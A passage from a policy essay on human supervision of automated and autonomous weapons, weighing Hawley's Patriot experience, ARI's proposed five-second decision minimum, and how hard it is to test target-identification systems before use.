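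The executive branch has moved faster, towards wider use of AI. In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy for adopting AI at "wartime speed" (ARI). In June, President Trump directed the armed forces and security agencies to speed up adoption (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The mission statement Vincent quotes is about building unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, and does not mention how people will supervise them.

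The new command could still help with one of Hawley's complaints. Its planners gave themselves until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics. Operators who spent a career with these systems would have time to become experts, provided that the services did not promote them away from the console.

### Is supervision an unreasonable demand?

All of these remedies assume that a properly prepared person can supervise the machine. Hawley came to doubt this after 35 years with Patriot. He writes that calling for reliable supervision of a complex automated system "is an unreasonable performance expectation", and that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for the job.

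In Hawley's account, an automated system takes over the routine work, so its operator gets less practice and gradually loses her skill and her awareness of what is happening. She has to stay alert for hours while nothing goes wrong, which people do badly. When something goes wrong, the cause is probably an unusual case that the designers did not foresee. She then has to understand it and act within seconds, with less practice than the operator of an older, manual system would have had. Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground", where the machine is too unreliable to leave alone but too automatic for a person to supervise well. Accidents there are "normal" in the sociologist Charles Perrow's sense that the system's own characteristics make them inevitable.

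The record of air defence supports this argument, but Hawley also complains that the Army never gave crews enough training or time in the job. If the Army did not try thorough training, its crews' failures cannot show that such training would fail. Hawley himself cites aircraft carrier decks and nuclear submarines as places where people stay wary for long periods, though he adds that some such organisations had to build subcultures that put them at odds with the rest of their service.

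The argument also applies much better to a missile battery crew, who wait for rare alarms and must act in seconds, than to a targeting analyst who has half an hour for each nomination. If the analyst fails, the more likely causes are stale data, a long queue or a commander who dislikes refusals, and an organisation can change all three.

One option for fast systems is to use them more narrowly, in keeping with Hawley's call for "prudent use". The Army's later rule, which reserves automatic mode for missiles, is an example, but it relies on the machine to tell a missile from an aircraft. A commander could avoid that reliance by limiting when and where the system may fire automatically, such as only in a zone closed to friendly aircraft or only during a missile attack. Such limits would have been awkward in the crowded skies of 2003, but a commander can work them out calmly beforehand, which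 is the kind of judgment people are good at.

Others would slow the decision down. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It says that people can grasp very little of a situation in less than about three seconds, and that extra time stops helping much after about seven. Part of the evidence is a laboratory study of car drivers, whose task was different from deciding whether a radar track is an aircraft.

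ARI presents five seconds as a bare minimum and says that operators also need training, good displays and a supportive command. Even so, the proposal would do little about the failures that motivate it. ARI relies heavily on the Patriot shootdowns as evidence, but it would exempt defensive systems that cannot afford a delay, and Patriot is an obvious candidate. It says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, while other accounts give them about a minute, and either is longer than the proposed minimum. The reported check of Lavender's suspects took four times as long as ARI's rule would require. Two people dividing the work could spend five seconds on each decision and approve more than 1,000 targets an hour. A commander in a hurry might also treat the legal minimum as enough.

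The remaining option is to prove the machine safe before anyone uses it, rather than rely on the operator. Auto-GCAS shows that this can work for a narrow task that engineers can test thoroughly. Target identification is much harder to test. To be 95 percent confident that a system mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, testers would need about 30,000 trials without one such mistake. If developers updated the software every 90 days, as they did with Maven, and testers repeated the trials each time, they would have to run more than 330 a day. They could do this in simulation, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulation.

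Conditions in war may also differ from those in the tests. According to ARI, Maven's image recognition was trained on pictures of the Middle East and was of little use when the Americans tried it on refugee movements in Ukraine in 2022. Developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. Kelly's bill would require new tests after a significant software update or a change in the operating environment. ARI proposes that suppliers document a system's training data and known failures before the Pentagon buys it, which would at least warn a commander about to use the system somewhere new.

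Even when a weapon is more autonomous, a person still chooses where it may operate, for how long and against what, and usually has more time to think than an operator watching a screen. But that person depends on testers to find out how often the weapon makes mistakes and in what conditions. The Senate committee's bill would give this testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.
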